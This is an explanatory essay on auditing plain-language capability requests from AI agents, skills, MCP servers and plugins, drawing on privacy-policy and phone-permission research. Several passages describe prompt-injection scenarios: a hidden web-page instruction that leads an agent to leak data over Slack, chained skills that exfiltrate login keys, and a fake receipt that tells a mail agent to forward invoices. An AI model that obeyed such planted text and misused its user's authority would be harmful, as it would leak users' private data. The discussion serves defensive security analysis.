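# Can capability requests written in natural language be audited?

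## How agents and plugins ask for powers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, searching the web or sending mail. It needs powers over somebody's data and accounts to do this. Developers, and sometimes the agents themselves, often state that need in ordinary sentences, which are called capability requests. These can appear in an add-on's description, when a user connects an account, or in a message while the agent is working. Auditing a request means working out what the software could do with the power, and whether the task needs that much.

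The developer of a hypothetical receipt-sorting plugin might justify it in one sentence: "I need access to your email to organise your receipts and keep your accountant up to date." This gives a source of data and two purposes, but the plugin's actual access depends on software and settings that the person reading the sentence may never open.

### Agents, tools, servers, skills and plugins

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an executable program with a defined set of arguments. It might query a calendar, send an email, or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). To use a tool, the model writes a structured call that names the tool and its arguments. The surrounding program, known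 as the runtime, executes the call and adds the result to the record that the model reads next, so the model never accesses a mailbox directly. An agent filing last month's receipts might search the mailbox, read the results, search again with better terms, and then write a spreadsheet.

The runtime therefore holds the powers, which it gets from the user. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and three similar systems. To work on a person's behalf, these agents need credentials for that person's online accounts and access to local files. A permission is a power that a system allows a program to use. Its scope is the set of limits on which data, actions and recipients it covers and how long it lasts.

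Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling outside tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, which governs MCP, describes it as one shared contract that replaces a custom connection for each tool. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The application that contains the agent, called the host, controls which connections to allow. A server may run on the user's own computer with the user's access to files, or it may run elsewhere and hold a credential for an online account.

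A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). According to Pirch and colleagues, a skill describes how to reach a goal and the model picks the tools at run time, so the same skill can produce different actions with a different model, task or surrounding conversation. They say people commonly mistake a skill for a program that runs from top to bottom.

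The word "plugin" has changed meaning. The plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 ran on their developers' servers, and each could perform only the operations in a typed list that the developer had to supply. OpenAI reviewed them before publication, partly by hand. Li and colleagues use them as a benchmark and find later formats loose by comparison. In a current coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, a plugin is a bundle that can combine skills, further agents, automatic commands and MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. The receipts plugin is one such bundle. It contains a skill with instructions for recognising and filing a receipt, a script that extracts the amounts, and an MCP server for mail.

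### What an installed skill inherits

A program has ambient authority when it holds powers because it runs inside a session that already holds them. Skills commonly work this way. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes installing a skill as copying a folder to the place where the agent looks for skills. The skill then runs inside the agent's session, with the session's shell, files, network connection and credentials. It gains no new privileges of its own, but it can direct an agent that already has them.

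Suppose the user's agent can already read and send mail, open everything in the home folder and run shell commands. The user then installs only the receipts skill. The user may see no permission request for the mailbox, because the agent already has access to it. If the skill's instructions also told the agent to look for bank statements, or if its script uploaded the folder of tax returns, the session would already have the necessary access. The developer's sentence about receipts would not prevent either. Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority but uses it for the wrong party. This exposure does not require a malicious author, and seven in ten of the marketplace skills that Pandey and colleagues examined have at least one elevated power.

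Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that had permission to read its conversation history and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. An instruction hidden in a web page about a software bug could re-enter the agent's context through the stored history. Both permissions were genuine, but neither meant that the user had agreed to send retrieved information to a recipient the attacker chose. The receipts plugin has a similar pair of powers, since an agent that can read and send mail can forward a receipt to the accountant or to anyone else.

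Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what a person approves and what the approval covers. The person approves a description, but the approval extends to every action available to the agent, lasts into later sessions, and remains in force if the author rewrites the skill after installation. This account fits some runtimes better than others. In Claude Code, the user's permission settings apply even after a skill is installed, so a command may still trigger a permission prompt. Li and colleagues also note that the same skill can run in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) on Anthropic's developer platform and with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, where isolation is optional. The authority a skill inherits therefore depends on the session, and the skill's author wrote the description without knowing which session that would be.

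### Where the request appears as prose

The receipts plugin's justification for the powers it requests could appear in five places. These places differ in who writes the text and in whether the user's decision is enforced, meaning that a mechanism outside the plugin blocks anything the user did not grant.

| Place | Writer | Main reader | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's instruction file | Skill's author | The agent | None in the format |
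| Tool description | Server's developer | The agent | None for the text; the host can block a call |
| Account-connection screen | Account provider, for scopes the developer picks | The user | The provider refuses calls outside the scope |
| Developer's rationale | Developer | The user or a store reviewer | No technical check |
| Approval prompt | Runtime and agent together | The user or a classifier | The runtime blocks a denied action |

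The instruction file, named SKILL.md, opens with a short header. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a name and a description there, and sets no format for the instructions that follow. A request for power can turn up anywhere in this text. The specification's own examples include the line "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet", which belongs in an optional free-text field on compatibility. Claude Code accepts that field and does nothing with it. Li and colleagues give a sample skill whose instructions allow the agent to read any PDF "from the current working directory". That looks like a limit, but it is guidance to a model, and the format supplies nothing to stop the agent from opening a PDF elsewhere. (The header can also hold a list of allowed tools, which in Claude Code switches off approval questions for those tools and leaves all others available.)

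Agents read these files in stages. At startup, the agent sees the name and description of every installed skill. It loads a skill's full instructions once it judges that skill relevant. When the instructions call for a script, the runtime runs it and returns only the output, so the agent can act on a result without having seen the code that produced it.

A tool description serves a similar purpose for a single tool. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool's definition has a name, a schema for its arguments and an optional plain-language description, which the model partly relies on when choosing tools. The receipts plugin's mail server might offer `search_emails` with the description "Finds receipts in the user's inbox", even though its code would run any search. Developers can add hints, such as a label marking a tool as read-only, but a server can carry that label and still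 delete files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it leaves the design of that step to each application.

Limits are firmest at the account-connection screen. If the plugin's developer wants access to Gmail, they pick from a fixed list of scopes, and Google writes the wording for each. These range from "Send email on your behalf" to "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail". After the user agrees, Google issues a credential, and its servers reject any call outside the scope. The scopes are coarse, though. None covers only receipts, and the sending scope does not restrict messages to an accountant. Google also checks the credential without seeing which skill inside the agent prompted the call. Once issued, the credential becomes part of the agent's ambient authority, which every other skill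 inherits.

Alongside the provider's fixed wording, developers usually give a rationale, which is their reason for requesting a permission. The sentence about receipts and the accountant is an example. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also allows for a rationale. A server that needs something from the user in the middle of a task can send a free-text message that explains, in the wording of the MCP software kit, "why the interaction is needed".

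Unrollme, a service that needed access to people's inboxes to help them unsubscribe from newsletters, is a real case close to the receipts example. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, people who declined access saw a message that it was only for spotting newsletters and that "we'll never touch your personal stuff". A later version said that the company needed to scan for subscriptions, but left out that it would also collect receipts from the inbox and sell the purchase information in them. The agency alleged that thousands of people changed their minds and signed up after such assurances. Unrollme passed the receipts to its parent company. When the FTC finalised a settlement, it noted that such receipts can include a person's name, addresses and purchases. The newsletter purpose was real, but users could not learn from the message that there was a second one, and the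 correction came from a regulator years later.

Approval prompts come last, while the agent is working, and ask a person to allow or deny an action. A typical one in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a question with four answers, among them yes, no, and yes without asking again for commands of that form. The runtime supplies the frame of the prompt, but in Anthropic's developer interface the description is a parameter that the model passes with the command, so the model that requests a power also describes its purpose. Claude Code, not the model, enforces the user's answer, so no sentence in a skill can overrule a refusal. But the answer applies to the whole command. If the receipts agent described a command as "Save receipts to the accounts folder" and the command also copied them to an outside address, a yes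 would allow both actions.

### Who could check a request

Three parties could audit the receipts plugin: the user, a reviewer at the store that distributes it, and an automated checker.

Only the user knows who the accountant is and whether the accountant should see pharmacy receipts. The user also sees the rationale, the account-connection screen and any prompts. With some effort, the user can open the instruction file too. Anthropic advises people to review the pre-approved tools of any skill that comes with a shared code repository before running Claude Code there. Reading the script requires knowing how to program, and if the mail server runs on the developer's machines, the user can't see its code at all.

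A store reviewer can look at the package before anybody installs it, question the developer, and refuse publication. Google does something like this for access to its accounts. Even read-only access to Gmail is on Google's *Restricted Scopes* list, and Google's *Examples of Common Issues* tells developers how to delete an "overly broad scope" and submit again. The major community marketplaces for skills require no security review, according to Li and colleagues, so skills often have no such reviewer. A reviewer also can't see the session in which the plugin will run. The MCP post on hints gives the example of a mail tool, `search_emails`, whose danger depends on which other tools the agent has. A reviewer who approves the receipts plugin cannot know whether a given user's agent also has a tool for posting to public websites.

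An automated checker is a program, often itself a language model, that reads requests and software in bulk. *SkillScope* (2026) divides a skill into metadata, instructions and code. A checker with the whole package can compare the three and could notice, for example, that the receipts skill's description mentions only email while its script opens the user's photo folder. Pandey and colleagues had a model read every file in each of 6,309 skill packages, a volume few human reviewers could match, and also ran skills in a sandbox to record what they did. Li and colleagues note that even a complete reading of a skill's contents does not reveal everything an agent will do with them across all the tasks users might set.

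Checkers can also review an action just before it runs, when the exact command is visible. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, Claude Code now starts sessions in a mode where a classifier decides most approval prompts for the user. The classifier can examine the command that would send the receipts, but it can judge whether the address belongs to the accountant only if the user or a record in the session has supplied that information.

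## What a written request can and cannot settle

Auditing a capability request means determining what it would permit, whether the task needs that much, whether the statement is true, and whether anything limits the software to what was stated. The receipts plugin's request, "I need access to your email to organise your receipts and keep your accountant up to date", settles none of these.

| Question | What the sentence gives | What an auditor would still need |
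|---|---|---|
| What would it permit? | "Access" to email, which could mean reading, sending or deleting | The scopes the developer picked, and the session's other powers |
| Does the task need it? | Two purposes | What this user wants done, and whether a narrower power would do |
| Is it true? | The developer's word | The code, the mail server's behaviour, any later version |
| Does anything hold the software to it? | Nothing | The limits that the account provider and the runtime enforce |

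A request can describe a plugin truthfully and still grant more access than its purposes need. Suppose the developer picked the Google scope that covers reading, sending and permanently deleting mail. The plugin might do exactly what the request describes, yet neither purpose requires deletion. With narrower scopes for reading and sending, the plugin might have roughly the access it needs, but Google would still let it send mail to anybody. Need also varies with the user. Someone who prefers to send the accountant a spreadsheet by hand has no reason to grant sending at all. An auditor has to start with what the request permits, because nobody can judge whether a task needs a permission without knowing what that permission allows.

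### The argument against prose

The case against auditing ordinary sentences has four premises: vague words can fit several scopes, readers cannot see what the writer left out, a sentence does not reveal intended use, and a sentence does not constrain what the requester does. If all four hold, a person who approves a request on its wording alone has not audited it. Most of the evidence on wording comes from privacy policies, which are company statements rather than requests by software, but which also describe in ordinary language what somebody will do with a person's data.

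"Access to your email" could describe a program that reads subject lines or one that can delete every message. *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues, 2016) builds a taxonomy of vague terms from 15 privacy policies and uses people's paired comparisons to rank the terms, singly and in combination. In surveys by Bhatia and colleagues, people became less willing to share personal information as vagueness increased. *Modeling Language Vagueness in Privacy Policies using Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Fella and Liao, 2018) lists 40 vague terms in four groups, including "depending", "generally", "may" and "some". But even a reader who is wary of a vague request like "access to your email" can't tell from it which scope the developer picked.

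Even experts disagree about what a written policy allows. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues asked privacy experts, graduate students and crowd workers about the same policies. The groups' interpretations differed enough that the researchers thought the policies could count as legally deceptive. Public Citizen's *What to do about privacy policies?* describes a study in which court-appointed experts also interpreted common provisions inconsistently. These experts had to decide what a policy allowed, for example when a failing company wanted to sell its customer data.

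Omission is harder to assess, though some omissions are easy to find. In *Semantic Incompleteness in Privacy Policy Goals*, Bhatia and Breaux (2018) treated each statement as a form with blanks for who acts, on what data, why, under what condition and, for transfers, to whom. They filled in the blanks by hand for 281 data practices in the policies of five American retailers. Only 12.6% of the statements about transferring data gave a purpose, and 45% gave no condition. Their counts also imply that at least 32 of the 87 transfer statements named no recipient, and only one of 19 statements about keeping data gave a duration. They read each statement by itself, so some of the missing details may appear elsewhere in the policy. A capability request is often only one sentence long, with no other text that could supply the missing details.

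A checklist of required details can help a reader notice when a request leaves one out, but it can't reveal a second purpose that the writer never mentioned. Unrollme's message stated a purpose, finding newsletters, so it would have satisfied the checklist's purpose requirement. The premise that readers can't detect omissions is therefore right about undisclosed uses but too strong about missing details.

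People tend to fill gaps in what they read. *Going Against the (Appropriate) Flow* (Shvartzshnaider, Apthorpe and colleagues) cites earlier experiments in which readers of an incomplete scenario supplied the missing facts from their own expectations. A vague purpose can also reassure people. Bhatia and Breaux added "to provide you services", a phrase that would fit almost any use of the data, to a bare statement about collecting personal information, and willingness to share rose by about half a point on an eight-point scale.

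A clearly written request can still be false about intended use. An honest developer and a dishonest one can write the same words about receipts. With agents, even the honest developer may not know what the software will do, because the model picks its actions at run time. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) describes natural-language authorization as inherently ambiguous and dependent on context, which leaves the agent to work out the limits of its own authority. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes turning the user's current request into a short-lived certificate that narrows the tools available. If the user asked only for a list of receipts, the certificate could withhold the sending tool from the agent. The paper states that it does not prove that every later use of the returned data fits the purpose.

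The last premise, that a sentence binds nothing, is true of the software but only partly true of the developer. Even a skill's list of allowed tools does not limit the skill to those tools. But the law can hold a company to what it says. Bhatia and Breaux point out that American regulators may compare a policy with actual practice after a breach or misuse, and the FTC's case against Unrollme rested on what the company had told its users. Regulators can put this kind of pressure only on a developer they can find.

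### When reasonable permissions combine

A precise, complete and honest request can still be dangerous when combined with another. Permission to read data lets a program open it but doesn't limit where the program sends it afterwards. Permission to send mail lets a program send messages regardless of where their contents came from. If the receipts agent has both permissions, it can pass both checks and still email a bank statement to a stranger, because neither check covers whether the data it reads may be sent to that address.

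*Scan Before You Install* gives an example with two skills by different authors. A backup skill copies the user's login keys into an archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder to a public clipboard service, on the assumption that the folder contains only diagnostic files. An attacker who controls a web page that the agent reads could get the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill, without changing either. The paper assumes that approving each skill does not by itself approve every transfer of data between them.

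*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) defines compositional harm for privacy law. Each step must be lawful in itself, the harm must depend on every step, and the whole chain must carry information out of the setting where somebody shared it, against the norms of that setting and with a real effect on the person. The paper distinguishes this from risk that merely accumulates, as when two weakly protected systems are worse than one but a reviewer can see the weakness in each. In a compositional case, a reviewer who looked at any single step would be right to find nothing wrong with it, so reading individual requests more carefully would not help. The reviewer would need to know what else the agent can do, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on such accumulation among the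 main unsolved problems.

#### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's classic account of a program misusing authority it legitimately held, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, as the debugging file. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it write over the billing records.

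A reviewer would probably have approved both powers, since the compiler had to save its statistics and users had good reason to choose where their output went. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its licence and the user, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The staff added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and at one point the rule for opening a file had fourteen logical operators.

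Hardy's preferred remedy was a capability, a word that has a narrower meaning here than in "capability request". It is a reference that both identifies a particular file and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the output. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from systems that check a program's name against a list of rights.

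An agent that reads mail is in a similar position to the compiler. Surapani and colleagues observe that the agent has authority to read the inbox, and that strangers can write text that arrives there. A message disguised as a receipt could tell the agent to forward last year's invoices to a new address. If the agent complied, it would be using the user's authority for the stranger's purpose. The user currently grants the plugin a general power to send mail, along with a sentence that mentions an accountant. Hardy's remedy would give the plugin authority to write only to the accountant's address.

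#### Contextual integrity

Hardy's story shows how a transfer can escape control, but an auditor also needs a way to tell which transfers are wrong. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that information should move according to the norms of the setting it comes from. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives a medical example of one kind of norm, that it is appropriate to tell a doctor about one's physical condition but not one's salary. Other norms govern where the information may go next. A patient expects a doctor to consult a specialist but would be shocked to learn that the doctor had sold the same facts to a marketing company.

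*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five parts of a norm of this kind: the subject of the information, its sender, its recipient, its type, and the "transmission principle". The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as with consent, in confidence, or because the law requires it. If a description leaves out any of the five, people may interpret it differently.

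The receipts sentence does moderately well by this standard. It names a type of information (receipts) and a recipient (the accountant), and it implies a sender and a subject. It doesn't state a condition, such as requiring the accountant to keep the receipts confidential or limiting the transfer to tax records. A pair of permissions called "read mail" and "send mail" does much worse, because it covers sending a pharmacy receipt either to the accountant for a tax deduction or to an insurer, which contextual integrity treats as different acts.

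The theory also has gaps. It describes how information moves, and Nissenbaum has become "increasingly persuaded" by a colleague's proposal to add a sixth part for how the recipient uses it. Inference is another difficulty. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which applies the five parts to agents, lists as a typical privacy failure a case where the agent withholds a sensitive fact but reveals enough for the recipient to work it out. For example, an accountant who sees a year of hospital parking receipts may be able to infer an illness without seeing a diagnosis. Even a single mailbox mixes work, family, money and health, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the relevant contexts and norms may be hard to identify in advance when one agent works across many services.

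### What prose does better than fixed fields

The same theory also supports writing requests in prose. The receipts sentence names an accountant, which no Gmail scope can do. Nissenbaum prefers the word "norm" to "rule" because norms can be implicit, approximate or local. People convey such norms easily in ordinary language. Most adults would understand "Only the receipts my accountant would want for the tax return", but it would be hard to build from a menu of permissions, because a fixed vocabulary covers only the distinctions its designers foresaw.

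Prose does not have to be vague. In *VASH*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,145 privacy policies and found an average of about 100 vagueness-related terms in each. They also counted about eight cases per policy of what they call false vagueness, where specific examples explain a broad term such as "information". Any developer can add such examples, though on these figures companies seldom do.

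Ordinary readers can also extract much of the information in prose if someone tells them what to look for. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark the sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle (the conditions on sharing) in 48 excerpts from privacy policies. Of 141 workers, 99 passed a screening test. When the researchers combined the answers by majority vote, 96% of the marked items were right. But the workers missed about a third of the senders and conditions that experts had marked, and an auditor would want those details.

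Moving the same content into form fields makes blanks easy to spot and gives a program something definite to compare with the software's behaviour, but it doesn't make the content true. A developer can enter "recipient: accountant" and send the data elsewhere, just as an MCP server's read-only label can be false. Fields can also become too dense to follow. In one statement from Facebook's 2018 privacy policy, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues counted three senders, six types of information and seven conditions, which a reader could combine in 126 ways. A form that listed each combination on its own line would be exact, but few people would read it.

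Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, describes a transparency paradox in privacy notices. A notice that covers every transfer and exception goes unread, while a short, plain one omits details that matter. She compares this with surgery, where patients sign consent forms they only partly understand. She thinks this works because medicine has training, licensing and professional oversight. If she is right, a user could sensibly approve a short request without being able to audit it, provided that someone else had checked the software and something enforced the limits. Many skills have neither an independent check nor enforced limits.

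### What would count as evidence of auditability

The survey results above measure how wording affects people's willingness to share, not whether the people who agreed were right to. To establish that requests can be audited, a study would have to show that an auditor can tell justified requests from unjustified ones better than chance, at a cost somebody would accept.

Discrimination here means approving a larger share of the justified requests than of the unjustified ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of it. If 50 of 1,000 requests are unjustified, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time but doesn't discriminate at all. A checker that flags 40 of the 50 unjustified requests and 95 of the 950 justified ones is right only 89.5% of the time, but it discriminates well, approving 90% of the justified requests and 20% of the unjustified ones. Whether that many false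 alarms are tolerable depends on who has to deal with them. A store might accept 95 false alarms to catch 40 bad plugins, but a user who met false alarms at that rate during ordinary work might start ignoring them.

Such a study also needs a way to score auditors' judgments that does not depend on the sentence. Somebody has to specify the user's task, run or inspect the software, and decide whether it used more power than the task required. The hardest fair test would attach the same sentence to two plugins, one that only files receipts and one that also sells them. An auditor who sees only the sentence cannot do better than chance at telling them apart. In a real store, the sentence might still carry some information if careless or dishonest developers write differently from careful ones, but a dishonest developer could copy the better wording once reviewers began to rely on it. Researchers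 can separate the value of the sentence from that of the other evidence by giving some auditors the sentence alone, others the sentence with the exact scopes, and others the whole package.

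## Surveys and field studies of phone permissions

Phone permissions provide the longest record of how people deal with capability requests, and they are easier to judge than requests from agents. *SCOPE* (2026), a study of how apps explain permissions, reports that Android generates the text of the permission dialog and developers cannot change it. Every app therefore gets the same wording for the same permission, and the system blocks whatever the user refuses. People who struggle to judge these requests are unlikely to do better with a sentence written by a plugin's developer.

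### Lists before installation

Until 2015, Android users had to accept all the permissions an app requested or cancel the installation. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. The developer listed the ones the app requested in a file inside the package, and the user saw them on the last page before installation, grouped under large headings such as "Services that cost you money". Each permission had a smaller label, which the user could tap for a longer explanation.

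Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), tested whether people noticed, understood and acted on these lists. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. They also watched 25 other people install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop, without telling them the study was about security. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of 24 people (17%) looked. Ten more knew that the page listed permissions but didn't look, and three of those ten said they used to read the list and had stopped. The other ten (42%) didn't know the list existed. With only 24 people, the true share who look could be anywhere from 5% to 37%, but the survey found almost the same figure among people recruited differently.

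The comprehension test gave each survey respondent three randomly drawn multiple-choice questions, each about what one permission would allow. Of the 302 who answered all three, eight (2.6%) got all three right, and the average score was 21%. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. At least one correct option appeared in 53% of answers, so many people knew roughly what a permission was about but misjudged how far it went. The headings probably contributed to these errors. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 35% who chose phone calls.

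Knowing the app did not help much. In the coffee shop, people explained the permissions of an app they had recently used, and on average they got 39% of them right. Felt and colleagues then asked whether that app could send text messages without the user's knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Among the 21 people whose app had no such permission, 11 thought it could send texts anyway, often because it had internet access or could read the phone's status. One participant who had done some Android programming made the same mistake. To rule out texting, a reader has to know that Android has a separate permission for it. Anyone reading a capability request has this problem, because the request lists only the capabilities requested, and the reader has to work out what that excludes.

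Five of the 25 people could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation, but one of those five could not explain any permission correctly and another could explain only two out of seven. Only two of the 25 paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had cancelled an installation because of them.

### Prompts during use

Runtime prompts appear when an app first tries to use a protected resource, so the user has some idea what the request is for. Apple introduced them with iOS 6 in 2012, and Android followed with version 6.0 in 2015. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) attributes Android's change to evidence that people ignored the permission lists shown at installation and that simpler lists did not improve comprehension. Android's designers had foreseen a drawback of runtime prompts. They had originally put permissions on the installation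 page because they expected frequent prompts to teach people to press "OK" without reading.

Runtime prompts are also shorter than the old lists, and each covers a group of related permissions. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell what a group contained. They showed 180 Android users and 179 iPhone users four real prompts each and asked what the app could do if the user agreed. Only 6.1% answered all four questions correctly. That is a low score, though it is not comparable with the 2.6% from 2012 because the number of questions and the options differed.

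Scores varied widely by permission. On Android, 80.5% of answers about location were fully correct, compared with 10.3% for the phone group and 8.3% for contacts. The phone prompt described the permission as letting an app "make and manage phone calls", and about three quarters of respondents did not realise that it also let the app read the phone's unique identifier, which companies can use to track a person. Android 10 later restricted access to such identifiers. Respondents also overestimated what some permissions allowed. Across both systems, 37.3% thought that camera permission let an app look at existing photos, which needs a different permission.

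Better wording seems to help users understand permissions. When Apple's location prompt offered a choice between "always" and only while the app was in use, 83% of iPhone respondents understood that "always" included times when the app was in the background. Shen and colleagues contrast this with a 2013 finding that 17% of users knew background apps could have the same access as the app on screen. The two studies asked different questions, so the wording may not account for the whole gap, though the prompt did show people the distinction when they had to choose.

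iPhone dialogs have a further complication. Apple requires developers to supply a reason and prints it inside the system's own dialog, whereas Android leaves such reasons optional, as *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes. More than half of the iPhone users (54.7%) in the survey by Shen and colleagues did not know that the developer had written that sentence. A user who takes it for Apple's own statement may give it more credit than it deserves.

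The move to runtime prompts was also slow. Shen and colleagues collected settings from 4,636 Android phones in 2018 and found that 61.8% had at least one app that received all its permissions at installation because it was built for an older version of Android. When asked about such an app, 38.3% of Android survey respondents wrongly expected it to request permission again later. The owners of the 4,636 phones had all installed a tool for checking permissions, so they may not be typical.

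### Decisions on people's own phones

*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) examined people's permission decisions in everyday phone use rather than in a quiz. The researchers built an Android app that ran in the background and recorded each decision. They recruited participants through online advertisements in ten countries and regions, and 1,719 stayed for the required 30 days. These participants made 36,152 permission decisions and refused 16.7% of requests. Refusals were most common for the microphone (30%) and least common for storage (12%). Among the nine countries compared, the average refusal rate ranged from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina.

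After some of the decisions, the app asked whether the person had expected the request. People refused 26.9% of unexpected requests and 12.2% of expected ones. This difference remained after Cao and colleagues adjusted for country, type of permission, privacy attitudes and other factors, which suggests that people use context when they decide. But an expected request is not necessarily justified. When participants predicted at installation which permissions an app would need, they mostly named ones it never requested during the study. Cao and colleagues suggest that people may have grown used to apps asking for more than they need.

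Cao and colleagues also found that people refused 7.1% of requests that followed an explanation from the app, compared with 15.4% of requests without one. This is an association, and the main count misses some refusals because some apps show their own dialog first and never trigger Android's prompt if the user taps "Not now". Cao and colleagues identified 540 of these refusals in English alone but did not adjust the rates, reasoning that only 15% of apps showed explanations. The study logged 1,804 explanations that led to a recorded decision, and 7.1% of those is about 128 refusals. Adding the 540 would raise the refusal rate to roughly 28%, well above the rate for requests without explanations. That calculation is crude, since one person may have dismissed the same dialog several times, but it means we cannot conclude from the 7.1% figure that explanations persuade people to accept requests.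 Experiments that assign explanations at random would test this better.

Android's own prompts cover only a small part of what apps do, because an app can usually keep using a permission once it has been granted. Mendes, Brandão and colleagues studied these unprompted uses in *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy* (2022). They lent phones to 93 people in Portugal for at least a week, with each person's own apps installed and a modified permission manager. Whenever an app checked for a permission, a prompt asked the person to allow or deny it and to say whether they expected the request, given what they were doing. The phone then reused each answer for 30 minutes. Apps made about 35 checks an hour per person, too many for anyone to answer them all, and participants answered 65,261, about 3% of the total.

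Participants had not expected 46% of the requests they answered. They allowed 92% of the expected requests and 38% of the unexpected ones. Overall they refused about a third, twice the rate that Cao and colleagues recorded. Much of this gap is probably due to the difference in method, because the modified phones also reported requests from apps running in the background, and participants expected only about a third of those.

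In 15% of answered requests, a participant refused a permission that they had earlier allowed the same app to use. The phones ran Android 9, which would have granted these requests silently. Mendes and colleagues call these cases privacy violations. Some may instead be mistakes or signs of fatigue, since people answered an average of 25 prompts a day, but at least some very likely reflect a real change of circumstances. Someone might let a messaging app use the microphone for a voice message but object if it uses the microphone an hour later. Newer versions of Android address part of this problem. Android 10 lets people allow location access only while they are using the app. Android 11 added one-time permissions and withdraws permissions from apps unused for months.

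Seven in ten participants were aged 18 to 24, and 57% came from computing, so the study's exact percentages may not carry over to other groups. The result about changing answers is still relevant to agents, because a single grant of mailbox access covers every later search, including ones the user would have refused.

### Privacy information in app stores

Privacy labels in app stores give users a second way to inspect an app before installing it. Apple introduced its labels in December 2020, and Google followed in July 2022 with its Data Safety Section. Developers fill in the labels using a fixed vocabulary that the store defines. The labels describe what data an app collects and why, but unlike permissions, they do not limit what the app can do.

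Few people seem to use the Data Safety Section. Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *From Discovery to Decisions*, interviewed 19 Android users in the United States about how they choose apps, and 18 tended to skip it because they overlooked it or found it too dense. Fifteen routinely checked star ratings, reviews or download numbers. Some relied on other people's judgement. One woman said she checked less carefully when her husband or a friend had recommended an app, because she assumed they had already checked it.

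Felt and colleagues suggested that the minority of users who understood permissions could protect everyone else by writing reviews. But when Shen and colleagues read the 1,000 most helpful reviews of a popular free game, they found only 14 that concerned permissions, so a good rating mostly means that people liked the app.

The interviews also contain some of the better evidence that users can audit a request. Fourteen of the 19 participants described asking themselves whether a permission made sense for the app. One had bought a camera for looking inside ears and deleted its app when it asked for contacts. She could see that an ear camera had no use for contacts without knowing exactly what the permission covered. This check works when the permission is plainly unrelated to the task. It would not catch a receipts plugin that asks for the whole mailbox, because receipts do arrive by email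 and the request is excessive only in how much email it covers.

People who do read the labels may misunderstand them. Keswani, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *User Understandings of Technical Terms in App Privacy Labels*, asked 24 iPhone users and 22 Android users to define the terms on their own system's labels. They counted a term as widely understood if at least two thirds of people got it right or partly right. By that measure, Android users understood 40 of 47 terms and iPhone users 21 of 41. The researchers then gave 27 of the poorly understood terms to 383 people as multiple-choice questions. Only 4.7% correctly identified what Apple means by "Sensitive Info", a category that includes race, religion and biometric data. Three quarters thought it covered phone numbers and addresses. For "Device ID", 9.6% were right. Because this test used only the hardest terms, its scores are weak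 evidence of how well people understand labels as a whole.

The failures suggest how a fixed vocabulary goes wrong. People understood "Race and Ethnicity", "Sexual Orientation" and "Political or Religious Beliefs", which Google's labels list separately. They did badly with terms containing "Other", since nobody can tell what "Other Info" includes without seeing the full list of alternatives. People had the same difficulty with text messages in 2012. Ordinary words can also mislead when the store gives them a special meaning. Android users broadly understood "Data Collected", but 10 of 22 thought it included data that an app processes only on the phone, which developers do not have to report.

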